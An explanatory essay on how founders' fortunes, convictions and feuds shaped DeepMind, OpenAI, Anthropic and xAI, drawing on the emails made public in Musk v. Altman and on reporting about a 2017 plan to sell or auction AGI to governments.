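# How Individual Wealth and Personal Feuds Have Shaped Frontier AI

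## The founders, the donors and the question of their influence

A frontier lab trains AI models that are among the most capable of the day. There are few such labs, and four of the best known (Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI) came out of one circle of acquaintances, who invested in each other's companies, hired away each other's staff and in some cases faced each other in lawsuits. Rich individuals supplied much of these labs' initial funding. Would frontier AI look much the same today if a handful of these people had never quarrelled, or had never been rich?

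The extent of the founders' and donors' influence matters for AI safety as well as for history. If a few people have steered the field, safety work that depends on them could end when a donor goes bankrupt or a founder has a change of mind. Replacing them would change little if computing costs and competition have mostly determined the field's direction.

### The people

Elon Musk runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. He invested early in DeepMind, co-founded OpenAI, later sued it, and started xAI to compete with it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was president of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator when he and Musk launched OpenAI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, came from the payments company Stripe. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's first research director, had co-written a 2012 paper on image recognition. R&D World's *The DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI saga*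 (2026) dates the modern era of deep learning, the method behind today's AI, from that paper. Sutskever also sat on the OpenAI board that removed Altman in November 2023. Altman returned a few days later.

Dario Amodei led the development of OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, and his sister Daniela Amodei was a manager there. He is now chief executive of Anthropic, and she is its president.

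Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former game designer, co-founded DeepMind in London and led it until August 2026. Google's parent company, Alphabet, then made him chair of the lab and chief scientist of Alphabet, and put Koray Kavukcuoglu in charge of the lab, as the news agency ANI reported in *Alphabet AI Shakeup* (2026). Larry Page co-founded Google and was its chief executive when it bought DeepMind. Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook (now Meta), also wanted to buy DeepMind.

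Three others matter mainly for their money. Dustin Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and became a philanthropist. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer, co-founded Skype. Sam Bankman-Fried ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX until it collapsed in November 2022, and a US jury later convicted him of fraud. All three had invested in Anthropic before FTX collapsed.

### From DeepMind to Safe Superintelligence

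Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Almost nobody in industry was attempting this, so DeepMind did not begin as a split from another lab. Its first institutional money was $2.3 million from Founders Fund, the venture capital firm of PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel. That bought nearly half the company, according to 虎嗅网's *DeepMind往事* (2026), an essay on the Chinese business site Huxiu that draws on Hassabis's biography. Musk added $5 million, and a round in 2013 raised $25 million. Google bought the lab in January 2014 for about $500 million according to R&D World, or $650 million according to 虎嗅网. Musk had tried to stop the sale. He told Hassabis, "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry," according to Fortune (2023), which drew on Walter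 Isaacson's biography of Musk.

OpenAI followed in December 2015 as a non-profit, with Musk and Altman as co-chairs. Its founders meant it as a counterweight to Google, as they also wrote in letters that later became court exhibits. They hired Sutskever away from Google as well, with a salary of $1.9 million. The donors named in OpenAI's announcement (2015) included Altman, Brockman, Musk, Thiel, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Amazon's cloud business. Together they committed $1 billion, though the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. Musk contributed $38 million, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

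The Amodeis and five colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic at the beginning of 2021. Anthropic (2021) announced its first funding round, of $124 million, that May. Tallinn led the round, and Moskovitz and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt joined it. Bankman-Fried led the next round, of $580 million, which Anthropic announced in 2022.

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018. He incorporated xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on AI systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. xAI first reported outside funding, of about $135 million, in a securities filing that December. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. Sutskever left OpenAI in mid-2024 to found Safe Superintelligence, which raised $1 billion from venture capital firms within a few months.

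The founders of every lab in this chain after DeepMind had left an earlier lab or set out to oppose one. But the chain is a selection, so it is weaker evidence for the power of personal quarrels than it seems. It leaves out DeepSeek, the Chinese lab that startled Silicon Valley in early 2025. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, spent some fifteen years in computerised trading and had no shared history with Musk or Altman. The Hangzhou journalist 沈 (2026), in *梁文锋和哈萨比斯两个为AGI下注的人*, pairs him with Hassabis as two men who bet on AGI. DeepSeek shows that a lab can become prominent without a feud behind it, but it is weaker evidence against the importance of wealthy, single-minded founders, since Liang was one.

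### The personal and the structural account

Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) opens with the boldest statement of the personal account, that the boom in generative AI might not have arrived so quickly without the rivalry between those two companies. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, drew a similar lesson from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. She said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) that the future of AI still depends on "a remarkably small group" of people and their rivalries. Musk himself told *The Economist* that his founding of OpenAI and Anthropic's later departure from it had sped up the race he wanted to slow, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). He is not a neutral judge of his own importance, but his claim is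 somewhat more credible because he is admitting that his plan backfired.

If the personal account is right, we should expect chance events in individuals' lives to determine which labs exist. We should also expect labs with similar money and hardware to behave differently under different founders, and companies to change course when their founders leave. We should sometimes see leaders accept commercial losses to beat or spite a particular person.

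A structural explanation is that impersonal forces, such as cost, competition and available technology, have shaped frontier AI. Karen Hao, a journalist who has written at length about OpenAI, made a similar argument in a Guardian column in May 2026. She wrote that if OpenAI lost its lead, another barely distinguishable competitor would take its place, and she counted Anthropic among the candidates despite its better reputation. Carl Tobias, a law professor at the University of Richmond, told reporters, in a story published by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that AI would probably go on "even if it isn't OpenAI".

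On this view, labs should converge on the same products and the same safety compromises, whoever runs them. Breakthroughs should follow openly available advances such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which eight Google researchers published in 2017. When one company stumbles, another should soon fill the gap. And people should set aside their hostility when enough money is at stake.

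In February 2026 Musk called Anthropic "evil", but in May SpaceX agreed to give Anthropic full use of Colossus 1, the Memphis data centre that xAI had built to compete with rivals such as Anthropic. It has more than 220,000 Nvidia processors. R&D World reports both events. A feud that governed Musk's decisions should have prevented the contract, but his hostility gave way, at least once the price was high enough.

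Many people hold both views, and the two are compatible. In the column that Glasswings reposted as *The Elon Musk v Sam Altman battle is a distraction* (2026), Hao also describes the race as inseparable from the clashing egos of the very rich. Egos might explain why the race is so frantic, while costs and markets explain why no single competitor is essential to it.

Both accounts should also be treated with caution because each can be useful to the people it describes. *Sam Altman's Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction* (Aronoff, 2026) argued that attention to chief executives' character suits them because it displaces talk of regulating their companies. The structural account can give founders an excuse, since a founder who thinks somebody will build AGI regardless has a reason to build it himself. Amodei has likened himself to Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear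 chain reaction, according to *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026), a digest of the journalist Kevin Roose's book on the lab leaders. Szilard concluded that once scientists knew how to make the bomb, America had to build or control it or lose to Nazi Germany. A founder who reasons this way is acting on the structural account, but his decision to build is also evidence for the personal account.

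### Fortune, conviction and feud

Personal influence has at least three drivers: fortunes, convictions and feuds. A fortune matters through the money spent. A conviction is a belief that somebody acts on, often before others share it. A feud is hostility that changes a decision, so dislike alone does not count. For example, at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Altman and Amodei declined to join hands on stage with the other guests and awkwardly touched elbows, but this is not known to have affected any decision.

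Hassabis believed in AGI and needed money for DeepMind. Thiel had money but, according to 虎嗅网, no great faith in AGI. He liked bets that other investors rejected, and he hesitated when DeepMind wanted more money after 2012, just as AI was becoming fashionable. Musk had both money and conviction. After Hassabis told him that a powerful enough AI could follow human settlers to Mars and destroy them there, Musk invested $5 million to keep an eye on the technology.

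Feuds are harder to identify, because from outside they usually look like principled disagreements. Page called Musk a "speciesist" for putting human beings ahead of digital minds, and Musk has testified that the exchange helped to motivate OpenAI. It was an insult between friends, but also a serious dispute about whether it is acceptable for machines to replace people. The date is uncertain. The New York Times' *Ego, Fear and Money*, based on interviews with more than 80 people, describes an argument at Musk's birthday party in 2015. Isaacson's biography, as Fortune summarised it, describes the two men fighting over AI at a birthday party in 2013, shortly before Musk tried to stop Google from buying DeepMind. There may have been two arguments, but only the earlier one could have caused Musk's attempt to block the sale.

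Distrust of a chief executive can be a grudge, but it is also a reasonable argument about safety if that executive may one day control a dangerous technology. Amodei told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic's founders all believed in scaling up models and in strong safeguards, and that they trusted one another. Keach Hagey and Berber Jin, in a *Wall Street Journal* account of the Anthropic split republished by To Vima, found both worry about safety and old resentment over power and credit.

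People also explain their motives afterwards, when they have something to gain. In court, Musk accused Altman and Brockman of stealing a charity. OpenAI's side replied that he resented not getting control and wanted to help xAI. The jury found in May 2026 that he had sued too late, so the verdict did not settle which side was right about his motives.

A feud and a principle usually lead a person to the same act, such as leaving to start a rival. They lead to different acts when a friend does the offending thing, or when sticking to the principle requires a sacrifice. One test is therefore whether the person would have decided the same way if someone they liked had taken the same position. By July 2026, five months after calling Anthropic evil and two months after the data centre contract, Musk was describing Amodei as a principled man with real worries about AI. Perhaps he had learned something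 about Amodei in between, but it is at least as likely that his judgements of character follow his business interests. Either way, they are weak evidence about what Anthropic is like.

### The counterfactual test

A person's counterfactual influence is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without them. It can only be estimated, and three questions make the estimate more disciplined: what changed, would someone else have done it, and how soon?

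The answer to "what changed" should be something definite, such as a lab, a release date, a grant or a clause in a law. The answer to "would someone else have done it" should name real candidates who had the means and a motive at the time. The answer to "how soon" is how much later a replacement would have acted. If another donor would have paid for the same lab a year later, the actual donor's influence is one year's head start, plus whatever the substitute would have done differently with the lab. Those differences can matter more than the head start, since a lab that starts a year late under an owner with other aims may be very different.

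Thiel's $2.3 million does well on this test, but only for a limited period. It kept DeepMind going when, according to 沈, most investors dismissed any mention of AGI. Other possible funders are hard to find in 2010 or 2011, but there were plenty by the end of 2012, when Google paid $44 million for the tiny company of the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and his students, including Sutskever. DeepMind had bid $10 million for it. In 2013 Google and Facebook both wanted to buy DeepMind, and Facebook offered more. Thiel's money therefore probably kept one particular team alive and gave it a head start of two or three years. The price of entry has risen steeply since. Microsoft reportedly invested $10 billion in OpenAI in January 2023, which very few private fortunes could match. A single patron (a wealthy individual, or a foundation that one person or family funds) probably matters less at that scale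 than at DeepMind's beginning.

Altman's influence on the release of ChatGPT is harder to judge. In late 2022 OpenAI heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Altman told staff to fast-track a competing product, according to four people who spoke to Reuters, and ChatGPT came out two weeks later. His order brought the release forward, but the public would probably have had a chatbot within months anyway, since Anthropic was already building one. Those months may still have mattered a good deal. Google responded with a rushed and faulty product, lost more than $100 billion in market value, and then merged its two AI labs under Hassabis.

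The feud between Altman and Amodei may not have caused the hurry, since any chief executive might give that order on hearing of a rival's product. To show that it did, we would need some evidence that Altman would have waited if the rumour had concerned a company whose leaders he had never fallen out with. There is a stronger case that the quarrel mattered earlier. The rival that alarmed Altman existed because the Amodeis had left his company two years before, so the question is whether, and when, a lab like Anthropic would have appeared if they had stayed.

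## What the court records show about the founding of OpenAI

We know more about how OpenAI began than about the beginnings of any other frontier lab. This is because Musk, one of its founders, sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, and the case made years of private emails and text messages public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation on the forum LessWrong, reproduces many of them in full. *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024) presents a selection that suited the company's own case. *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* (Field, The Verge) lists the exhibits that became public in the first days of the trial.

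The founders wrote these messages before anyone knew which lab would succeed or who would sue whom, which makes them better evidence of motive than anything the same people said later. But the two sides chose most of what became public. In December 2018, for example, Musk wrote that humanity's future was in the hands of Hassabis, whose name OpenAI blacked out but the trial exhibit shows. OpenAI also cut a remark by Brockman that Hassabis had created an industry body, the Partnership on AI, "to steal OpenAI's thunder". OpenAI may only have wanted to spare third parties, but the cuts removed some of the clearest signs of personal rivalry.

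The founders also kept some things out of writing. Altman told Musk in December 2018 that he would rather not discuss fundraising or hardware by email, and several of the 2017 threads end with a plan to talk at the weekend. The absence of a motive from the emails is therefore only weak evidence that nobody had it.

### A lab to get there before Google

Altman made the first proposal. On 25 May 2015 he wrote to Musk that humanity was almost certainly going to develop AI whatever anyone did, so it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator. A non-profit would hold the technology for the world, and the researchers would be paid like start-up employees if the project worked. Musk replied two hours later that the idea was "probably worth a conversation".

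In June Altman proposed the first plan for keeping AGI out of one company's hands. He suggested a governing board made up of himself and four billionaires: Musk, Moskovitz, the Microsoft founder Bill Gates and the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Where it was unclear what that meant, "the 5 of us would decide". Musk answered, "Agree on all."

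That board never met. By November Altman was planning a board of himself, Musk and Sutskever, who would later elect two outsiders. The board would have to consent before anyone released a technology that might endanger humanity. Altman had called this a "second key".

Musk changed the plan in several ways. Altman wanted to call the lab YC AI, after Y Combinator, but Musk insisted that it be independent. Musk also wrote the first draft of the announcement's opening, and much of it survived. Altman had suggested starting with a commitment of $100 million, but on 22 November Musk told Brockman that they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook. He proposed announcing $1 billion and offered to cover whatever the other donors did not provide.

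Musk was afraid of DeepMind. His first idea for a name was Freemind, meant as the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". On 11 December, the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to the whole team. The founders responded by raising salaries from $175,000 to $275,000. In February 2016 Musk told Brockman to pay whatever it took to hire the best people. He said DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

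Musk wrote this privately to a colleague about a pay decision, so he had little reason to exaggerate, and the fear plainly affected how much he promised and how much OpenAI paid. His message is much weaker evidence about Hassabis himself. The messages contain hardly any facts about Hassabis's intentions and a fair amount of gossip. In July 2018 Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, passed on a rumour that some DeepMind staff met in a London coffee shop, without their phones, so they could talk without Hassabis hearing. One of her sources was Altman, who ran a competitor.

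The founders' public language deserves more suspicion because it was partly meant to recruit staff. Musk told Altman that the "whole point of this release is to attract top talent", and the release presented OpenAI as a lab for people who cared more about the mission than about pay. Openness was also partly a way to recruit. In January 2016 a correspondent warned Musk that publishing advanced AI for anyone to use could be dangerous. Sutskever replied to Musk, Altman and Brockman that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that it was fine not to share the science, although sharing was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied only "Yup". The founders did not conceal this entirely, since Brockman drafted a similar answer for Wired two months later.

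### Musk's quarrel with Page

Musk testified that "OpenAI exists because Larry Page called me a speciesist," according to Robertson and Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial live. The story rests largely on Musk's own account, which he gave the jury more than ten years after the event, in a lawsuit where it helped him to appear as the founder who cared about humanity.

The emails neither confirm nor refute the claim that Musk's quarrel with Page led to OpenAI's founding. Those from 2015 in the archive mention Google and DeepMind but not Page, and the invitation to start a lab came from Altman. At most, the quarrel explains why Musk accepted and why he promised so much, and even that is uncertain. His early stake in DeepMind shows that he was worried about the technology before Google owned the company, and he would probably have found Altman's proposal attractive even if he and Page had not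 quarreled.

### Computing power and control

Musk had doubts about the non-profit form from the start. In November 2015 he wrote that an ordinary company with a non-profit alongside it would probably be better, though he proposed a pure non-profit the same month. In December 2016 he told associates at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that the non-profit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move", because people felt less urgency.

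The need for more computing power made the question pressing. In June 2017 Sutskever told Musk that a large cluster of machines had previously let a lab run many experiments at once, but not much bigger ones. New methods now let hundreds of processors work on one experiment, so a lab could run an experiment 100 times larger than one machine could handle in about the same time. To compete, a lab therefore needed 10 to 100 times more hardware than before. OpenAI's program for playing the video game Dota 2 already used more than 1,000 processor cores per experiment.

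In July Sutskever proposed expanding from 600 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, to 5,000. They would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run for a year. Musk usually gave $5 million a quarter, so a year of his donations would have covered this expansion. Later ones would be harder to fund because Sutskever expected hardware spending to grow exponentially every year and thought AGI would eventually need up to $10 billion of hardware.

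Over the next month Musk, Brockman and Sutskever agreed that OpenAI should become a company. Brockman reported on 13 July that Musk thought the non-profit might no longer be the right structure. On 21 July Musk forwarded an article about China's AI ambitions as another possible reason "to change course". Brockman replied with a schedule in which OpenAI would stay a non-profit until the end of 2017, be a for-profit from 2018, and become a government project at some unspecified date. On 11 August OpenAI's program beat the world's best Dota players in one-on-one matches, which Musk called "the triggering event" for the next step.

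According to AP, Musk's lawsuit accused Altman and Brockman of turning OpenAI towards profit behind his back. That is hard to believe about the decision in principle, because he helped make it. The accusation more fairly describes his complaint about what came later, especially the deals with Microsoft.

The negotiators disagreed about control. Zilis met Brockman and Sutskever in late August and sent Musk her notes. The two men's one non-negotiable condition was an "ironclad agreement" that nobody would have absolute control of AGI, so power over the company had to be spread out after two or three years. They were willing to give Musk more control if he spent more time on the company, but not if he spent less. Musk replied that this was very annoying and that they should go and start a company. Later that month his money manager, Jared Birchall, told him he had withheld the usual $5 million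 quarterly payment and asked whether to keep withholding it. Musk said yes. The payments therefore stopped some weeks before the talks collapsed.

In early September Brockman wrote that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning between 50% and 60%. Birchall then sent Musk a share table that gave him 51.20% and gave Altman, Brockman and Sutskever 11.01% each, which left just under 16% for everyone else. OpenAI presents the majority stake as Musk's demand, while Birchall described the table as the one "that Ilya and Greg are proposing". These accounts can both be right, because Sutskever and Brockman seem to have written down what Musk had told them he required. OpenAI also says that Musk said on a call that he did not care about the equity for himself but needed to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars, though no published document supports this.

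Musk wanted to appoint four directors against the other founders' three, so that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company". He said this would change quickly, because the board would grow to 12 or 16 members and his four seats would end up with a quarter of the votes. But he also proposed that new directors could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. Any two of his four appointees could have blocked newcomers, so he could have stopped the promised dilution at any time.

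On 15 September, Birchall registered a new company for the purpose on Musk's instructions. On 20 September, Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he did not want this, but he had also told them that he had to be chief executive so that everybody would know who was in charge, even though he hated the role. They argued that OpenAI's purpose was to avoid a dictatorship, and that if they feared Hassabis might create one, they should not build a structure in which Musk could.

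In the same email, Sutskever and Brockman told Altman that they did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and they asked whether AGI was really his main motivation. They also admitted that they had kept quiet about control because of the prospect of a financial return.

Nine minutes later Musk replied that this was "the final straw". He said they could either leave and do something on their own or continue as a non-profit, and that he would pay nothing more until they committed to staying. Otherwise, he wrote, he would be a fool giving them free money to create a start-up. The next morning Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit structure.

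Brockman and Sutskever have a good claim to have acted on principle rather than out of personal animosity. They applied the same standard to a rival they feared and to Musk, whom they admired, and they risked losing their best-known donor. (Three months later, Sutskever still called Musk the "most overwhelmingly competent person in the world.") Musk's position is harder to defend as a matter of principle. He supported a for-profit for as long as he expected to control it and returned to the non-profit on the day that he could not. But his worry about funding other people's start-up was reasonable, and it does not depend on any view about AI safety.

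The records do not make Altman look much better. His enthusiasm for the non-profit lasted about six months. By March 2018 he was designing an investment for large companies that would cap their returns at 50 times what they put in. He may have changed his mind when donations fell short, or he may have expressed enthusiasm for the non-profit because that was most likely to keep Musk's support.

### Tesla, and Musk's exit

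OpenAI spent the following months looking for money. It considered an initial coin offering, the sale of a new digital currency to the public, but members of its safety team objected and Musk would not support it. Some donors were interested, and Brockman and Sutskever thought a determined effort could raise hundreds of millions of dollars. Altman was confident only of tens of millions. Holden Karnofsky led Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that had already funded OpenAI. He disliked the move towards profit and might have given more to prevent it. Altman mentioned $100 million, but Karnofsky had promised nothing.

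On 31 January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He saw two remedies, a major expansion of OpenAI or of Tesla's AI work, and asked Andrej Karpathy for his opinion. Musk had hired Karpathy, a researcher, away from OpenAI to Tesla in June 2017, joking that "the OpenAI guys are gonna want to kill me". Karpathy answered that DeepMind's operating costs had been about $250 million in 2016, excluding computing, and that OpenAI could not raise money on that scale. He said it should attach itself to Tesla "as its cash cow", with OpenAI speeding up self-driving and car sales paying for the research.

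Musk forwarded this to Sutskever and Brockman the next day, commenting that Tesla was the only path with any hope of matching Google. OpenAI's timeline dates this view to January, when he was still naming both routes. The dates are a day apart, but OpenAI's version makes him sound more fixed on Tesla than he was when he raised the alarm. According to OpenAI, he offered an immediate budget of $1 billion that would grow exponentially, but the staff did not want to work at Tesla.

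Musk left the board on 20 February 2018, publicly citing a possible conflict of interest with Tesla. In texts that month, Zilis asked whether she should stay "close and friendly" to OpenAI to keep information flowing. Musk told her to do so and said he would try to move three or four of its people to Tesla. In November he explained his departure to Gabe Newell, co-founder of the games company Valve, saying he had "lost confidence" that OpenAI could find the resources to be a counterweight to Google and had decided to try through Tesla instead. Musk had no obvious reason to mislead Newell, who was not a party to the dispute, but Musk's explanation leaves out the fight for control he had lost a year earlier.

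Reid Hoffman, one of OpenAI's first donors, helped fill the funding gap that Musk left. Zilis told Musk in April 2018 that the first investment round would probably be "largely Reid money". By December, Altman reported that OpenAI had enough money for about two years, even if it grew fast. OpenAI had been renting computers from Google, the company it was founded to beat, and Altman was negotiating to move its computing to Microsoft.

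Musk wrote on 26 December 2018 that OpenAI's chance of being relevant beside DeepMind was "0%. Not 1%" and that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". OpenAI announced its new company, OpenAI LP, in March 2019. The non-profit's board controlled the company. First-round investors, led by Hoffman and Khosla Ventures, could earn at most 100 times their money. Altman sent Musk the announcement in advance. After it came out, Musk asked Altman to state explicitly that Musk had no financial interest in the for-profit arm.

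### Pledged and paid

Musk had promised to make up any shortfall in the $1 billion OpenAI announced. He gave about $38 million, the figure used at trial, which is less than 4% of that total. OpenAI has put the amount at under $45 million, and a March 2025 court ruling put it at more than $44 million, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* (2025). The figures may differ because the parties counted different gifts. In March 2023, Musk himself posted that he had donated about $100 million.

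It would be unfair to treat the whole difference between the pledge and the payments as a broken promise, since the founders had planned to spend little of the money early on and Musk was still giving some in November 2018, after he had left the board. The pledge itself let the new lab compete with Google and Facebook for researchers, some of whom could earn several times as much elsewhere. Musk's name also helped OpenAI get hardware. In April 2016 he asked Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, whether OpenAI could buy an early unit of a new supercomputer, and Huang promised it one of the first.

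### What the trial decided

Musk originally brought 26 claims. By the time the case reached a jury in Oakland, California, four remained against the OpenAI defendants, according to a court filing by OpenAI (2026): unjust enrichment, fraud, constructive fraud and breach of charitable trust. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had dismissed three others because Musk had no standing to sue on behalf of the non-profit. She also excluded testimony about the danger that AI might destroy humanity.

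The trial lasted three weeks and included hundreds of pieces of evidence. On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to reach a verdict, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). They unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The cut-off dates for his claims ranged from August 2021 to August 2022, The American Bazaar reported, and he filed the federal case in August 2024. The emails help explain the quick verdict. Musk had seen the plan for OpenAI LP before its announcement in 2019, and in September 2020 he posted that Microsoft had essentially "captured" OpenAI.

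The jury's role was advisory, so the decision belonged to Judge Gonzalez Rogers, who accepted the verdict at once. She said there was so much evidence for it that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot", according to Fortune (2026). The jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about time limits, as The Decoder (2026) reported, and did not decide the allegations themselves. The closest thing to a ruling on the merits came in March 2025, when Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring. She called it a "toss-up" whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, and described the founders' emails as "highly suggestive" but not enough on their own to show that he was likely to win.

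Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Decoder and The American Bazaar report the announcement but not a filing. His prospects look poor. The judge pointed out that when the time limit ran out was a question of fact, and appeals courts seldom overturn such findings. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, thought that being able to appeal on such a point was very rare. Even a successful appeal would probably lead to more proceedings before any court ruled on the claims of betrayal.

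### OpenAI without Musk, or without Altman

OpenAI launched in December 2015 as a non-profit lab that paid well, aimed to build AGI and belonged to no large company. Altman would probably have started a similar lab without Musk, since he had the idea, a spare building, Y Combinator's lawyers and a list of other rich men to ask for money. But that lab would have been smaller, attached to Y Combinator and backed by perhaps $100 million, and it might have struggled to keep its recruits. The founders expected DeepMind to try to hire the team away on the day of the announcement, and Sutskever gave his final answer about an hour before the announcement was due. Musk had offered to telephone anyone who was wavering.

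It is harder to imagine Musk starting a lab without Altman. He had the money and was afraid of AI, but nothing in the 2015 emails suggests that he was planning a lab before Altman wrote to him. Gates, Omidyar and Moskovitz did not start one either. No obvious substitute was ready to found an independent non-profit for AGI that year, so the two men probably deserve credit for OpenAI's form and for several years of its head start. They deserve much less credit for competition in AI in general, because Google would have had rivals without OpenAI. Facebook already had a research lab and was hiring aggressively.

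The turn to profit is a better case for the structural account. By the summer of 2017, Musk, Brockman and Sutskever all favoured it because of cost, and they continued to favour it while disagreeing about nearly everything else. In early 2018 Brockman found an appetite for donations, but a "very large appetite for investments". Even the $100 million that Altman hoped to get from Karnofsky would have paid for little more than the first data centre. Other founders would have faced the same costs. The quarrel may have slowed the change. Brockman had planned for a for-profit from 2018, but OpenAI announced one in March 2019. Musk's withheld payments added to the pressure, but $20 million a year would not have kept OpenAI a non-profit for long.

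Personalities mattered far more in deciding who would control the company. If the others had accepted Musk's terms, he would have held a majority of the shares and been chief executive. Altman might well have left, and Microsoft would have had less reason to pay billions for a stake in a company that Musk ran. None of the impersonal forces required either outcome. OpenAI has said that it came close to accepting his terms, and Sutskever and Brockman were about to make their final commitment when they stopped to write their email.

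## What insiders say about the split between OpenAI and Anthropic

Whether a lab like Anthropic would have appeared anyway depends partly on why its founders left OpenAI. They negotiated their exit through lawyers, so the split produced no court exhibits like those in Musk's case. Most of what we know comes from reporters who interviewed the people involved, often years later and usually without naming them.

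Hao interviewed the most people, 260 in 300 interviews, for her book *Empire of AI* (2025). Of those interviews, 150 were with 90 current and former OpenAI employees. She also saw emails and Slack messages, according to an interview transcript on Coconote. Roose did more than 150 interviews with people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for *The AGI Chronicles* (2026). He also used unpublished company documents and research memos, according to the bookseller Porchlight Books. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz did more than 100 interviews for their *New Yorker* profile of Altman (April 2026). According to The Trichordist's *@RonanFarrow and @AndrewMarantz*, they also had internal documents, including memos in which Sutskever and other senior people accused Altman of misleading colleagues.

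For their *Wall Street Journal* article, Hagey and Jin spoke to current and former employees of both companies and to people close to the leaders, but they don't say how many. Hagey had already written a biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025). Reuters gives the number of sources for each claim, usually two to four.

These totals overstate how much evidence there is about the split itself. OpenAI had about 60 employees in 2017, so many of the 90 people Hao interviewed must have joined later, and only a handful of people attended each important meeting. Those same people probably talked to several of the reporters.

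### The group house and the firings

In early 2016 Dario Amodei, a researcher at Google, shared a house in San Francisco with his sister Daniela and her fiancé, Karnofsky, the grant-maker who later sat on OpenAI's board. Brockman knew Daniela from Stripe and often visited. On one visit he argued that AI developers should tell all 300 million Americans what was coming. Amodei and Karnofsky doubted it was wise to publicize the most bullish forecasts, and Amodei wanted to tell the government first. According to Hagey and Jin, Brockman decided years later that this conversation captured the difference between OpenAI and Anthropic.

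It probably did not seem so important then. Amodei joined OpenAI within months, and he and Brockman stayed up late together training AI agents to play video games.

The first serious grievance dates from 2017. Universe, a project to teach AI agents to use computers as people do, was going badly. Musk, who was providing most of the funding, asked Brockman and Sutskever for a spreadsheet of every employee and what each had contributed. Between 10% and 20% of the staff then lost their jobs, including a future co-founder of Anthropic. Amodei thought the firings were needlessly cruel and came to hold them against Brockman and Sutskever. If his distrust of them began there, Musk's way of managing his donation contributed to a split that happened almost three years after Musk left the board.

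### The countries plan

In autumn 2017, an ethics and policy adviser Amodei had hired gave OpenAI's leaders a presentation suggesting that the lab could coordinate AI companies, and later help them deal with the US government, as a step towards some international arrangement for advanced AI. Brockman saw a way to raise money. In Hagey and Jin's version, he proposed selling AGI to governments, and when Amodei asked which ones, he named the nuclear powers of the UN Security Council, so as not to destabilise the world order. Those powers include Russia and China. Amodei thought the idea was close to treason and considered quitting.

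Farrow and Marantz tell a harsher version. According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders*, they describe a plan to play world powers against one another, perhaps through a bidding war. Jack Clark, OpenAI's former policy director, now at Anthropic, called it "a prisoner's dilemma", in which every country would have to pay because not paying would be dangerous.

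Roose published his version in *The Atlantic* in September 2026. According to 龙's Chinese report of the extract, *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, five people told Roose that Brockman and Sutskever had designed an auction of rights to OpenAI's future AGI. They reasoned that governments would sooner or later take AGI away from private companies, so OpenAI might as well sell it and use the money to build it. 量子位's *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026), another Chinese report of the extract, describes an earlier stage in which OpenAI's leaders imagined a consortium of countries that would develop AGI together and share the profits and risks. This later became a competition for priority access.

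OpenAI told *The Atlantic* that it never considered selling AGI to any country, though it had briefly considered becoming an international project. It told *The New Yorker* that people had "batted around" ideas for encouraging cooperation between nations.

The denial may describe the consortium accurately but leave out the auction. In December 2017 Amodei sent Brockman, Sutskever and other executives an email objecting to the plan. He wrote that it would make an arms race worse, might lead to human rights abuses and would destroy OpenAI's moral legitimacy. That would be a strange reply to a proposal for international cooperation. Farrow and Marantz also reviewed documents from the time and concluded that the plan was real. So OpenAI's leaders very probably discussed something like a sale.

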